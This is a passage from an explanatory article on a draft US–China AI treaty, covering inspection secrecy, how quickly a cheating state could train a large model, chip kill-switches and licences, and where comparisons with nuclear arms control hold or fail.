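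Inspections could expose secrets on both sides. For a medium-sized training run, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data. The draft lets inspectors read them at the site but not take them away, and it allows more limited access to military and intelligence data centres. A ban on the largest training runs also helps protect secrets, because inspectors would not be watching either side develop its most advanced methods, as they would under a ceiling that let such work continue.

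These protections are incomplete. An inspector can remember a good idea without copying a file. Data centres that run existing models also hold those models' weights, which a spy could steal and use immediately. Lighter checks at military sites would also create an obvious place to cheat.

Trump's opposition to global regulation is another obstacle. The draft would give Washington a veto over the technical body's decisions, but an American company would still need a Chinese inspector's signature for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, which is the kind of foreign control Trump objects to. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a secure line between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most dangerous systems and advance notice of very large training runs. Advance notice would be a more useful test than the planned channel for AI incidents, because it would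 show whether the two governments could exchange information about development without either having to slow down.

A government that cheated might also succeed before others could respond. If it seized a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could match GPT-4's training in a little over two days, within the five days allowed for explaining a violation. GPT-4 was not superintelligent, and nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need. A run of 10^27 FLOP on the same chips would take about four months, long enough for others to notice and react. Algorithmic progress would shorten that time.

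Destroying all AI chips would give much more warning, perhaps a decade or more, because a country that cheated would first have to rebuild the industry. The draft rejects this option because it would also end useful services. It mentions two alternatives: switches that let each power disable the other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either would slow a breakout, but each government would have to accept that its rival could shut down part of its economy.

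### Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails

The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for chips. Advanced AI, like a nuclear bomb, currently needs a scarce physical input that few producers can make. Belfield finds that production is even more concentrated for AI chips, since many steps depend on one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy. In one of them, Mauricio Baker argues that verifying AI limits could become about as manageable as past nuclear verification if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods in advance.

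The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker once a model has been trained. Anyone with a copy of its weights can make another for almost nothing, whereas someone who steals warhead plans still needs plutonium. Chips also emit no radiation that detectors could find. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes slowly, but the computing needed to train a comparable AI model may fall by two-thirds in a year. In these respects AI is more like biological weapons than nuclear ones.

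The politics of AI also differ from those of nuclear weapons. Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, while private companies lead in AI and can release a new model before diplomats agree on a definition. Hatz notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. The NPT remained useful to other countries even after India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. The draft treaty assumes that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so it needs a success rate that no nuclear agreement has achieved.
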